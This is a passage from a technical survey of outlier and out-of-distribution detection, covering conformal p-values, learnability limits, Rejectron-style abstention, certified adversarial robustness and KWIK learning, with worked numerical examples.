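Class-by-class p-values prevent this. For each class, the developer compares the new input only with calibration inputs of that class, using a score for how poorly an input fits the class. The label set contains every class whose p-value is above 5%. A 2022 method by Guan and Tibshirani treats an input as an outlier if its label set is empty. The table shows three photographs that the pet classifier might receive.

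| Photograph | p-value for cat | p-value for dog | p-value for rabbit | Label set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.01 | Cat |
| Cat beside a dog | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.01 | Cat, dog |
| Aeroplane | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | Empty |

A real cat gets a p-value of 5% or less for "cat" at most 5% of the time, by the same ranking argument as before. Its label set can be empty only in those cases, so the false-alarm rate is at most 5% within every class. This limit still holds if rabbits become more common, as long as the rabbits themselves look the same. The method needs labelled calibration data, with at least 19 examples of each class for a 5% threshold.

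With a suitable score, the label set can separate an ambiguous input, which gets two labels, from an unfamiliar one, which gets none. Suppose the score for each class is 1 minus its predicted probability, and the classifier gives the correct class a probability above 0.6 for 95% of calibration photographs. The photograph of a cat beside a dog, with 0.5 for each, then gets an empty set and is wrongly counted as an outlier. An aeroplane that the classifier confidently calls a dog gets the label "dog", so it is not flagged. A score based on distance to each class's training examples avoids the first error, but it avoids the second only if the network's features place aeroplanes away from dogs.

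### Outliers in the reference data

The guarantee assumes that the calibration set contains no outliers, which is hard to ensure for something like a log of past transactions. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, give a bound for a calibration set of n₀ in-distribution inputs and n₁ outliers. With a threshold of α, the false-alarm rate is at most

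α − [n₁/(n₀ + 1)] · (1 − α − G),

where G is the expected share of the hidden outliers that score at or below the detector's cut-off.

Suppose 30 of 1,000 calibration inputs are outliers and the threshold is 5%. If all 30 score above the cut-off, G is zero and the false-alarm rate is at most 2.1%, because the hidden outliers take the top places in the ranking and a new input needs a higher score to count as extreme. If all 30 score below it, G is 1 and the bound is 5.15%. Bashari and colleagues warn that such low-scoring outliers can invalidate the test, but by their formula a small contamination can raise the false-alarm rate only slightly above the threshold. The main harm from contamination is that the test misses more outliers.

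Deleting the highest-scoring calibration inputs to remove outliers breaks the guarantee, because it also removes in-distribution inputs with high scores. Bashari and colleagues instead have a person check the 50 highest-scoring inputs and delete only the outliers. They tested this on CIFAR-10 photographs with six kinds of outlier and a target false-alarm rate of 1%. The table shows the results at 3% contamination, with detection measured relative to leaving the data unchanged.

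| Calibration set | False-alarm rate | Relative detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Contaminated | 0.5% | 1.00 |
| Top 3% of scores deleted | 2.7% | 2.79 |
| Outliers among the top 50 deleted | 1.0% | 1.52 |
| All outliers deleted (ideal) | 1.0% | 1.55 |

Checking 50 randomly chosen inputs and calibrating on only the clean ones detected nothing. Even with all 50, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 2%, which is above the 1% threshold.

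### Using all the data

Setting aside a calibration set leaves less data for training the score. Lee and colleagues avoid the split with "full conformal" detection. In the simplest version, they train the score on all the reference and new inputs together, without labeling which is which. Training then handles a new in-distribution input the same way as a reference input, so their scores remain exchangeable and the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee still holds.

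A more flexible version trains or selects a separate model for each new input. Each p-value is still valid by itself, but the p-values can now depend on one another in ways that invalidate the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee, and Lee and colleagues construct a case where the false discovery rate exceeds its target. They therefore replace p-values with e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number that averages at most 1 for an in-distribution input, so large values are evidence of an outlier. By Markov's inequality, the e-value of an in-distribution input is 20 or more with probability at most 5%.

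Their e-value, which the short proof above also uses, is (n + 1)/(1 + N) for inputs at or above the threshold T and zero for the rest. The matching procedure finds the largest k for which the k largest e-values are all at least m/(αk), and flags those k inputs. Each false flag adds 1/k to the share of flags that are false, and 1/k is at most α/m times that input's e-value. There are at most m in-distribution inputs, and their e-values sum to at most m on average, so the false discovery rate is at most α however the e-values depend on one another.

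In simulations with only 150 reference inputs, the one-model version detected more outliers than the methods that split the data, at every signal strength tested. The separate-model version also did well in most settings, including a test on language-model prompts, but it takes far more computation.

### Inputs that are unusual for their context

In a bike-sharing system, 300 rentals in an hour is ordinary at 8 a.m. but strange at 3 a.m., and a p-value that compares the count with all hours misses the difference. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization*, propose a p-value that accounts for context. They first estimate how extreme each score is among inputs with a similar context, such as a similar time of day. They then rank the new input's estimate among the calibration inputs' estimates with the usual formula. The ranking keeps the p-value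 valid even if the first step is inaccurate.

Comparing only similar contexts leaves little data for each estimate, so the method also uses the other new inputs. Some of these may be outliers, so the method gives less weight to inputs that look unlike the reference data. Benjamini–Hochberg alone no longer has a guarantee here, but Wu and colleagues use an adjusted procedure that does, provided that contexts have the same distribution in the calibration and new data. Even then, the false-alarm rate for a single input is an average over contexts, so the rate at 3:00 could be well above 5%.

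Context can also show where outliers are likely. Attacks on a network may cluster in certain hours, so an unusual connection in those hours deserves more suspicion. *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2026) divides each p-value by a weight that is larger where outliers seem common. Weighting the inputs unequally breaks their exchangeability with the calibration set as a whole, so the method pairs each new input with a spare in-distribution input and gives both the same weight. If the new input is also in-distribution, the two are equally likely to have the smaller weighted p-value.

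At any threshold, the number of pairs in which the spare input has the smaller value estimates the number of false flags. The method adds 1 to this number, divides by the number of flags, and requires the result to be at most α. At α = 10%, it therefore flags either no inputs or at least ten. Besides the training and calibration data, it needs one spare in-distribution input for each new input.

### Bounds on the actual share of false flags

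A false discovery rate of 10% means that the share of flags that are false averages 10% over repetitions of the whole exercise. In one repetition, that share could be 40%. If a dataset contains no outliers, every flag is false, and the guarantee means only that at most 10% of repetitions produce any flags. The guarantee fails if an analyst tries α = 5%, finds too few flags and moves to 10%.

Song, Jin and Candès (2026), in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, bound the actual share of false flags at every threshold at once. Their method uses the fact that the joint distribution of in-distribution p-values depends only on n and m, whatever the data or the score. A computer can therefore simulate it with uniform random numbers:

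1. Draw n numbers to stand for the calibration scores and m for the new scores, and compute the m p-values.
2. Record how many of them fall at or below each threshold t.
3. Repeat this many times and find a curve that about 90% of the simulated counts stay below at every t.
4. Divide the height of the curve at t by the number of real inputs with p-values up to t.

If the curve is at 20 and the detector flags 80 inputs, then with 90% confidence at most a quarter of the flags are false. This guarantee holds even if the analyst examines all the thresholds before choosing one. The bound is conservative because the simulation treats all m inputs as in-distribution, but Song and colleagues tighten it by estimating how many are in-distribution.

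In a test with 1,000 calibration inputs and 1,000 new ones, a tenth of them outliers, the bound held at every threshold in 96 of 100 runs. In a drug-selection experiment, a simulated analyst raised α until the procedure selected at least 5% of the candidates. The final α understated the share of false selections, but the bound did not. The bound is looser than necessary for someone who needs only one threshold, fixed in advance.

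### When the in-distribution data drift

All these guarantees rely on comparing new inputs with reference data collected earlier. If the in-distribution population has changed since then, exchangeability fails. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution and the detector flags the top 5%. If a new camera raises all scores by half a standard deviation, the false-alarm rate rises to 12.6%. If it raises them by a full standard deviation, the rate rises to 25.9%. A change that lowers the scores reduces false alarms but may cause the detector to miss outliers.

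Lee and colleagues restore the guarantee for a known shift by weighting each reference input by a density ratio, as weighted conformal prediction does for intervals. This can work when the developer knows how the reference data were selected, for example, when a survey deliberately sampled older people more often. Each weighted p-value is still valid on its own, but Benjamini–Hochberg loses its guarantee when applied to them together, so Lee and colleagues again use e-values.

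For an unknown shift, the developer would have to estimate the weights from unlabelled new inputs, which may include the outliers that the detector is meant to find. Drift and an increase in outliers can both raise the number of flags. Checking a random sample of the flagged inputs by hand would help to tell the two causes apart.

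## Guarantees that an outlier will be flagged

Conformal p-values can limit false alarms because the developer has a sample of in-distribution inputs. Developers rarely have a sample of future outliers, so guaranteeing a detection rate requires other assumptions. Sometimes even complete knowledge of the outlier distribution isn't enough to guarantee that outliers will be flagged.

### The limit when both distributions are known

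Let P be the distribution of in-distribution inputs and Q the distribution of outliers. The total variation distance, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of inputs. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Every detector obeys

detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + TV(P, Q),

because the inputs it flags are one such set. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, prove the same bound by a different route. One can draw an outlier by first drawing an in-distribution input and then replacing it with probability TV(P, Q). The detector flags the result only if it would have flagged the original or if a replacement took place.

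Suppose in-distribution inputs follow a standard normal distribution and outliers follow the same distribution shifted up by 1. The total variation distance between the two is 0.38, so a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate can catch at most 5% + 38% = 43% of outliers. The best detector with that false-alarm rate flags every input above 1.645 and catches 26%. More training data or a better measure of uncertainty wouldn't raise that percentage, because most of these outliers have values that are also common in-distribution.

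A detector that sees only the model's confidence faces a tighter limit. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) states that if half of all inputs are outliers, the detector's best possible share of correct decisions is (1 + TV)/2, where TV is now the total variation distance between the distributions of confidence for outliers and for other inputs. Computing a score from the inputs can reduce the total variation distance between the two groups but never increase it.

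### When the outlier distribution is unknown

Developers usually know neither Q nor how common outliers will be. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines whether an algorithm can still learn to detect outliers from in-distribution data alone. It defines OOD detection as learnable for a collection of possible pairs (P, Q) if, as the training data grows, some algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest error its class of detectors allows, at a rate that holds for every pair.

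They prove that this is impossible if the collection includes every pair, because some distributions overlap. In the normal example, the threshold with the fewest errors is 0.5 if half of all inputs are outliers, but 2.7 if only a tenth are. The training data contain no outliers, so they can't show which threshold is right.

AUROC doesn't depend on how common outliers are, but Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for it. Suppose the outliers could be shifted by either 1 or −1. Ranking inputs by their value gives an AUROC of 0.76 if the shift is 1 and 0.24 if it is −1. Ranking them by distance from zero gives 0.64 for either shift, so no single ranking is best for both.

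Fang and colleagues show that detection is often not learnable even when P and Q never overlap. For detectors built from fully connected networks, it is learnable in this setting only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but there are more than 10^7000 possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, far too many for any training set to cover.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, go further and show that a lack of overlap isn't enough even with no restriction on the type of detector. Their argument compares two situations:

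1. In-distribution inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the developer has 1,000 of them.
2. The in-distribution inputs leave out an interval one-millionth long, with its tiny share of probability moved elsewhere. All outliers sit at one point y inside that hole.

A sample of 1,000 inputs from the first situation avoids the hole with probability 99.9%, so the training data almost never distinguish the two situations. Suppose the detector accepts 95% of inputs between 0 and 1 on average. Then there is some y that it accepts with probability at least 95%, and if the outliers are there, it misses them at least that often. Flagging 5% of inputs at random would do as well. A larger training set doesn't solve the problem, because the hole could be even smaller.

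If a tenth of inputs are outliers, a detector that flags nothing is wrong 10% of the time. By the argument above, no detector can guarantee a lower error rate for every position of the hole. Garov and Chaudhuri state a slightly weaker bound, π(1 − π) for a share π of outliers, which is 9% here. Their example also refutes a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever the class of detectors is sufficiently simple and contains a perfect detector for each pair.

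### A detector that never misses

Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish two forms of learnability. With uniform learnability, the developer can state in advance how many training inputs are enough for a given error rate and confidence level, whichever pair in the collection is the real one. With non-uniform learnability, the algorithm still reaches the target and stops, but the number of inputs it needs depends on the unknown distribution, and the developer can't put a limit on it in advance.

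Some detection problems become learnable if every outlier lies more than a known distance from every possible in-distribution input. The detector then accepts any input within that distance of a training example and flags the rest. For example, if the inputs are numbers, the distance is 0.2, and the training examples are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, the detector accepts 0.5 and flags 0.65.

| Training example | Accepted range |
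|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 to 1.1 |

Together, these ranges run from −0.1 to 0.6 and from 0.7 to 1.1. The detector never misses an outlier, because each training example is in-distribution, so every outlier is more than 0.2 away from it. This holds for any number of training examples, and the gap is the only condition on how the outliers are distributed.

This guarantee comes with false alarms. If in-distribution inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the detector flags those between 0.6 and 0.7, a false-alarm rate of 10%. One more example at 0.65 would eliminate these false alarms. To bound the false-alarm rate for any distribution between 0 and 1, one can divide the range into five cells of length 0.2. An example anywhere in a cell makes the detector accept the whole cell, so false alarms can come only from empty cells. With 461 examples, the false-alarm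 rate is at most 5% with 95% confidence.

The number of cells grows rapidly with the number of dimensions. For ten-dimensional inputs all within a distance of 1 of one another, the proof by Garov and Chaudhuri allows for up to 10^15 cells with the same gap. Real data may occupy only a small part of that space and so require far fewer examples, but the general guarantee can't assume this.

Without a limit on how widely the in-distribution data spread, the learner is only non-uniform. Suppose there are 3,000 well-separated clusters, of which 2,000 are in-distribution and equally common, and the rest contain outliers. A training set of 1,000 examples covers at most half of the in-distribution clusters. The detector then flags at least half of new in-distribution inputs, and nothing in the training data distinguishes the unseen in-distribution clusters from the outlier clusters.

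The developer also has to know the gap in advance and can't learn it from in-distribution data. If the developer assumes 0.2 but the outliers are all at 1.05, the detector in the example misses every one.

Distance must also separate outliers from familiar inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that it may do so in the internal features of a suitably trained network. This is plausible for some outliers, but not for the unfamiliar dogs that Li and colleagues' network placed among the cats.

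### Other assumptions that restore learnability

Garov and Chaudhuri derive conditions that can replace a minimum gap. All the cases in the table assume that P and Q don't overlap. "Bounded" means that the in-distribution inputs lie within a known distance of one another.

| Further assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Known minimum gap | Yes | Yes, if bounded |
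| Known limit on how sharply the density of P or Q can change | Yes | Yes, if bounded |
| In-distribution region is convex (two or more dimensions) | No | No |
| In-distribution region is convex and P has a density | Yes | No, even if bounded |

A smooth outlier density helps detection in much the same way as a gap between P and Q. If Q has a continuous density and doesn't overlap with P, its density is zero at every in-distribution input and can rise only gradually nearby. Suppose inputs are numbers, with training examples between 0 and 1, and the density of Q can change by at most 1 per unit of distance. Within 0.01 of a training example, the density is then at most 0.01. A detector that accepts only inputs within that distance of a training example covers a total length of at most 1.02, so it misses at most about 1% of outliers. If P is the smooth distribution instead, the detector estimates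 P's density and accepts inputs where the estimate is high enough.

If the in-distribution region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, then it contains the convex hull of the training examples. A detector that accepts only inputs in that hull therefore flags every outlier, but it can also flag most in-distribution inputs. For example, suppose nearly all in-distribution inputs lie exactly on a circle, with a few inside it. The hull of a finite sample is a polygon that touches the circle only at the sampled points, so the detector flags nearly every new input on the circle.

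If P has a density, the boundary has probability zero and this failure disappears in the limit. The data can still lie in an extremely thin ring just inside the circle, and thinner rings need more examples. No single sample size is enough for every ring, so the last case is not uniformly learnable.

These results partly explain how detectors can work in practice despite the impossibility theorems. For example, Fang and colleagues prove that detection is learnable for images whose classes and style both differ clearly from those in the training data. They conclude that developers shouldn't expect one algorithm to work in every setting.

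### What unlabelled test inputs add

Even an unlabeled batch of test inputs contains information about Q. In the example with the hole, one input at y looks ordinary, but a hundred copies of it would stand out. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest studying such batches in future work on detection. Goldwasser and colleagues had already used them for a related guarantee, which limits wrong answers rather than missed outliers.

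In PQ learning, a classifier receives labelled inputs from P and unlabelled inputs from Q, and it may refuse to answer. With high probability, the share of inputs from Q that it answers wrongly plus the share of inputs from P that it refuses must be at most a chosen ε. P and Q can differ in any way, but the same rule, from a known class of limited complexity, must determine the correct labels for both.

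The guarantee doesn't limit refusals on Q, because Q may be so different from P that the classifier should refuse almost everything. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) notes that when P and Q are identical, the limit on refusals applies to both. When they differ, the refusal rate on Q exceeds the rate on P by at most TV(P, Q), by the same bound as before.

A simple example shows why the classifier needs the test inputs. Suppose numbers inside one unknown interval are labelled positive, all other numbers are labelled negative, and every training example is negative. The positive interval could lie in any gap between neighbouring training examples. Without the test inputs, the classifier could rule out errors only by refusing to classify any number in a gap, which means refusing nearly every new input. With the test inputs, it can refuse only those in gaps that contain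 more than k of them and label the rest negative. It then makes at most k errors, because the positive interval fits inside a single gap.

Goldwasser and colleagues generalise this idea in an algorithm called Rejectron:

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples.
2. Search the class for another classifier that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on as many of the remaining test inputs as possible.
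3. If the two disagree on more than a share ε of the test inputs, refuse every input on which they differ, and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise, stop and answer the remaining inputs with h.

The true rule is one of the classifiers in the search, and it agrees with h on the training examples. If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs it still answers, the search would find a disagreement at least that large and continue. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. The algorithm never refuses a training example, so it rarely refuses new inputs from P.

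Like an ensemble, Rejectron uses disagreement between plausible models as a sign that a prediction may be wrong. A guarantee is possible because Rejectron searches for the plausible model that disagrees most, rather than relying on a few training runs.

The amount of data it needs depends on the VC dimension d of the class, the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. With n training examples, n test inputs and a failure probability of δ, both the error rate on test inputs and the refusal rate on ordinary inputs are at most

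√((2d/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ).

For intervals, d is 2. With 95% confidence, the bound is 7.6% for 10,000 examples and 0.9% for a million. It holds even if an attacker who knows h replaces any of the test inputs. In ordinary learning from a single distribution, the error falls faster, roughly in proportion to d/n instead of its square root, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the square-root rate is unavoidable in general.

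The bound is much less useful for neural networks. With a VC dimension of one million, the bound falls below 10% only after about 6.7 billion training examples and as many test inputs. The algorithm also requires finding the classifier with the fewest errors on any given dataset, which nobody can guarantee for large networks. If the best classifier in the class is wrong on a share η of inputs, the combined rate of errors and refusals can't in general fall below a constant times √η.

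An unsupervised version, URejectron, looks for pairs of classifiers that agree on the training inputs but disagree on many test inputs, and refuses the inputs on which they differ. It works with any separately trained classifier but may refuse more inputs than necessary. In one experiment, the researchers trained a classifier on lower-case letters and tested it on a mixture of lower- and upper-case ones. URejectron refused mostly capitals, and the classifier was highly accurate on the remaining letters. In another experiment, they filled much of the test set with copies of letters that the classifier got wrong. A method that judges each letter without seeing the rest of the test set can't respond to such repetition.

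Later papers adapt PQ learning to other tasks. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) sets separate targets for errors and refusals. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) builds on Rejectron to test whether a whole batch of inputs has shifted in a way that is likely to harm a model. The most recent extension, *Learning When to Stop* (2026), covers models that learn to copy a demonstrator's sequence of decisions. Its algorithm, SeqRejectron, certifies whole sequences instead of single inputs.

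### Caps on confidence around one outlier

An attacker can keep an outlier from being flagged by altering it slightly to raise the classifier's confidence. Outlier exposure, which trains a network to be unsure on sample outliers, offers little protection. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) describes such a network that had low confidence on a photograph of a chimpanzee. The network became highly confident after hardly visible changes to the photograph, of at most 0.01 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1.

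Testing many alterations can't rule out a worse one, so Bitterwolf and colleagues calculate an upper bound on the confidence that holds for every possible alteration of that size. They use interval bound propagation, which applies interval arithmetic as CreINNs do, but with ranges for the pixel values and fixed weights. Suppose one unit computes 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. Its highest possible value is 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1 and its lowest is 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5. In general, the upper bound uses the highest value of each input with a positive weight and the lowest value of each input with a negative weight. Repeating this calculation layer by layer gives ranges for the differences between the classes' raw scores.

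Those differences cap the softmax probabilities. If a ten-class network's raw score for one class can't exceed any other by more than 1 anywhere in the region, the probability of that class is at most 1/(1 + 9e⁻¹), or 23%. A network trained to keep such caps low had a cap of 22.7% for the chimpanzee, while complete uncertainty would give each class 10%.

The caps are valid but can be far too high, because the method ignores relations between units. If two units always share the same value between 0 and 1, their difference is always zero, yet interval arithmetic gives a range of −1 to 1. These errors accumulate over many layers, so Bitterwolf and colleagues used fairly shallow networks and trained them to lower the caps on sample outliers. For CIFAR-10, they applied the caps to only the easiest 80% of the sample outliers, since some of the others showed the familiar classes.

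The table gives results for outliers from datasets that the networks hadn't trained on. The guaranteed AUROC is calculated with each outlier's confidence set to its cap, so no alteration within the stated limit can reduce the AUROC below this value. The column before it shows the lowest AUROC that the researchers' attacks achieved, on a smaller sample of outliers.

| Training data | Outliers | Largest change per pixel value | AUROC | AUROC under attack | Guaranteed AUROC |
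|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN house numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.981 |
| MNIST digits | Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 | 1.000 | 0.965 | 0.780 |
| MNIST digits | Handwritten letters | 0.3 | 0.990 | 0.538 | 0.033 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 |

The guarantee is almost perfect for the house numbers. For the letters, the true worst case could be anywhere between 0.033 and 0.538. On CIFAR-10, the two values are close and both are below chance, so an attacker can defeat the detector on many of these outliers despite the special training. Outlier exposure did worse under the same attack, with an AUROC of 0.110.

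Each of these ranges contains every value that one fixed network can produce for inputs in a given region. An ensemble's interval instead comes from varying the model on a fixed input. The ranges are not confidence, credible or prediction intervals. They have no coverage probability and require neither exchangeability nor a prior, and they can be narrow even where the network is completely wrong.

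A cap also applies only to the region it was calculated for. A low cap around one chimpanzee photograph doesn't guarantee a low cap around another, because the two will usually differ by far more than 0.01 per pixel value. If future outliers were exchangeable with a set of tested ones, the developer could limit the miss rate by applying the ranking argument for false alarms to outliers instead. But that assumption is hard to justify for outliers of unknown origin.

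### Later certificates

The need for shallow networks reduced accuracy on familiar images. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoid this by calculating bounds only for a small separate network that estimates the probability g(x) that an input is in-distribution. Their method, ProoD, combines it with an ordinary classifier for K classes:

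p(y | x) = g(x) · p(y | x, ID) + (1 − g(x))/K.

However confident the classifier is, the combined confidence can't exceed 1/K + g(x)(K − 1)/K. With ten classes, if g is at most 0.2 throughout the region, the combined confidence there is at most 28%. The classifier can have any architecture.

On CIFAR-10, ProoD had an accuracy of 95.0%, the same as an ordinary network, while the earlier method had 87.4% with the same sample outliers. With SVHN images as outliers, ProoD's AUROC was 0.983 without attacks and was guaranteed to be at least 0.533 for changes of up to 0.01. On larger photographs of animals, with aircraft as outliers, these values were 0.998 and 0.674.

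Meinke and colleagues acknowledge that neither ProoD nor any other method at the time could give a meaningful limit on the miss rate under attack when the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. ProoD must also be trained on suitable sample outliers. The researchers also prove that ProoD's confidence approaches 1/K as an input's values grow without limit in almost any direction, whereas ordinary ReLU networks tend towards complete confidence. This property offers little protection with real images, because their pixel values are bounded.

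Randomized smoothing caps confidence for networks that are too deep for interval bounds. It averages a classifier's output over many copies of the input, each with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) uses the fact that changing the input by a Euclidean distance r can raise this average by at most √(2/π) · r/σ. If the average confidence on an outlier is 0.60 and σ is 0.25, the average stays below about 0.80 for every change shorter than 0.063.

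That region is not directly comparable with the earlier ones. In a small colour image with 3,072 values, changing every value by 0.01 gives a Euclidean distance of 0.55, far more than 0.063. But the smoothed region allows any single pixel value to change by more.

Smoothing needs no special training, but the cap applies only to the averaged classifier. The developer also has to estimate the average from random samples, so the cap holds only with high probability and each estimate requires many runs of the network. Franco and colleagues combine a network that removes noise from images with a standard detector and a separate certified network like ProoD's.

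*Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) applies smoothing to photographs of manufactured goods. For images of metal grids, it reports a certified AUROC of 0.982 for changes with a Euclidean length of up to 0.2. Certifying larger changes requires more noise, which can hide the defects that the detector should find.

Another approach is to build a limit on sensitivity into the network. A function has Lipschitz constant L if changing its input by a distance r changes its output by at most Lr. If the score s has Lipschitz constant L, an outlier x with s(x) above the threshold τ stays flagged after any change smaller than (s(x) − τ)/L. With a score of 0.9, a threshold of 0.5 and L = 2, that distance is 0.2.

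*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of such networks in classification, explains that this kind of certificate needs only one run of the model. Finding a small enough L is difficult. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid value, but ten layers with a constant of 2 each give 1,024, so designers have to control the constants from the start. Common layers generally have a Lipschitz constant, but the standard attention layers used in transformers do not.

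Some recent detectors resist attacks in tests but have no certificate. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) introduces ROSS, a detector that computes an ordinary score on several noisy copies of an input. ROSS uses the median score and treats large variation between copies as further evidence of an outlier. Under attack, its AUROC was up to 40 percentage points higher than that of earlier methods. It also resisted changes to in-distribution inputs designed to cause false alarms, which ProoD's caps don't address. A stronger attack could still succeed. Meinke and colleagues had earlier broken two published defences with attacks adapted to each one.

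## Bounds over every model that fits the data

A developer can bound the true value for a new input by keeping every hypothesis that fits the data and reporting the range of their predictions. If the true function is one of those hypotheses, the range contains the true value, whatever distribution the input came from. This guarantee needs no assumptions about where outliers lie, whereas a guarantee that outliers will be flagged does.

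### A range for any input

Suppose outcomes follow y = wx with an error of at most 0.1, and the only observation is y = 2 at x = 1. Then w lies between 1.9 and 2.1, so at x = 10 the value of wx lies between 19 and 21. The set of all w in this range is called the version space. Likelihood-based credal sets also keep models that fit well, but a version space excludes only hypotheses that the data contradict. The bounds on wx require neither a calibration set nor exchangeability, and they hold however far x is from the training data.

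The guarantee holds only if the true function is in the class, and more data may not reveal that it isn't. If the true function is x² + 1, its value at x = 1 is still 2, but its value at x = 10 is 101. The difference between x² + 1 and 2x is (x − 1)², which is at most 0.09 for x between 0.7 and 1.3, so exact observations in that interval cannot rule out w = 2, however many there are. Three of them, at 0.7, 1 and 1.3, would narrow the range at x = 10 to between 19.9 and 21, which excludes the true value of 101. An observation of y = 5 at x = 2 would reveal the error, because it requires w to be at least 2.45 and leaves the version space empty.

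A larger class of models is more likely to include the true one but gives wider ranges. If the developer allows every quadratic a + bx + cx², the same three observations give a range of −79 to 281 at x = 10. This range contains 101 but is hardly useful. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes the same trade-off for credal sets, where a larger set gives stronger coverage but a less useful bound.

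### Answering only when every hypothesis agrees

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) turns this idea into a rule for when to answer. In its KWIK framework, an adversary picks the true function from a known class H and then picks the inputs one at a time. For each input, the learner either answers or abstains and observes the outcome. A run fails if any answer is off by more than ε. The probability of failure must be at most δ, and the number of abstentions must stay below a fixed bound.

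For a finite class of deterministic functions and outcomes without noise, a simple algorithm never fails:

1. Compute the prediction of every remaining hypothesis for the new input.
2. If they all agree, give that answer.
3. Otherwise abstain, observe the outcome, and delete every hypothesis that predicted something else.

The learner never deletes the true function, so any answer on which all the remaining hypotheses agree is correct. Each abstention deletes at least one hypothesis, because the predictions differed and only one of them can be right. The learner therefore abstains at most |H| − 1 times. Both results hold for any inputs the adversary chooses.

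In one example, a bar patron starts a fight whenever present, unless a second patron is there to keep the peace. The learner has to predict fights without knowing who these two patrons are. With 20 patrons there are 380 possible pairs, so the learner abstains at most 379 times, although the patrons can form more than a million different groups.

The class can also be infinite. If the correct output for an input x is w · x, where w is an unknown vector with d components, the learner can answer for any linear combination of inputs it has already seen, and it abstains at most d times. For example, after seeing that the output is 3 for [1, 1, 1] and 1 for [1, 0, 0], it can work out that the output for [0, 1, 1] is 2.

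Noise slows learning because a single outcome no longer rules out a hypothesis. To estimate a coin's bias to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, the algorithm abstains 738 times.

### How often the learner must abstain

Some classes require |H| − 1 abstentions. One example has a million inputs and a million hypotheses, each of which labels a different input positive and all others negative. Whichever new input arrives, one remaining hypothesis labels it positive and the rest label it negative, so the learner may abstain 999,999 times. A learner that always guessed "negative" would make at most one mistake.

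*Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) studied learners that can abstain but are also allowed a few mistakes. According to *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016), a learner allowed k mistakes on a finite class H needs at most (k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)) abstentions. With a million hypotheses, the bound is 2,000 abstentions if one mistake is allowed, 300 for two and 60 for five.

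Abstaining wherever the label is undetermined can be too strict even without distribution shift. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, point out that the learner may then abstain on every test input, as could happen with the unknown positive interval in the PQ learning example. Their method instead charges 1 for a wrong answer and a smaller cost c for an abstention. It then chooses where to abstain so as to minimise the highest average loss that any remaining hypothesis implies for the whole test batch. Its expected loss is at most

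c · TV(P, Q) + (2d/n) log₂ 3n,

where d is the VC dimension and n is the number of training inputs and of test inputs. For intervals and n = 10,000, the second term is 0.6%. The price is that the guarantee covers the average loss on the batch, not each answer.

*Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) studies the setting closest to outlier detection. An adversary inserts inputs into a stream of ordinary ones, and the learner can't tell which inputs were inserted. Wrong answers count against the learner on every input, but abstentions count only on ordinary ones. The true function must again belong to the class.

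For a class of VC dimension 2 and a stream of a million inputs, a learner that knows the distribution of ordinary inputs can guarantee at most 96 mistakes and, on average, at most two needless abstentions. If it doesn't know the distribution, and the adversary fixes the insertions in advance, it can achieve about T^a mistakes and dT^(1−a) needless abstentions over T inputs, up to constant factors, where d is the VC dimension and a is any number from 0 up to 1. In the same example, making the two numbers equal would mean roughly 1,400 of each error. Blanchard and colleagues prove that no learner can improve on this tradeoff for every class. A learner that makes almost no mistakes must, for some classes, abstain on a fixed share of ordinary inputs however long the stream is.

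### A worst case over plausible theories

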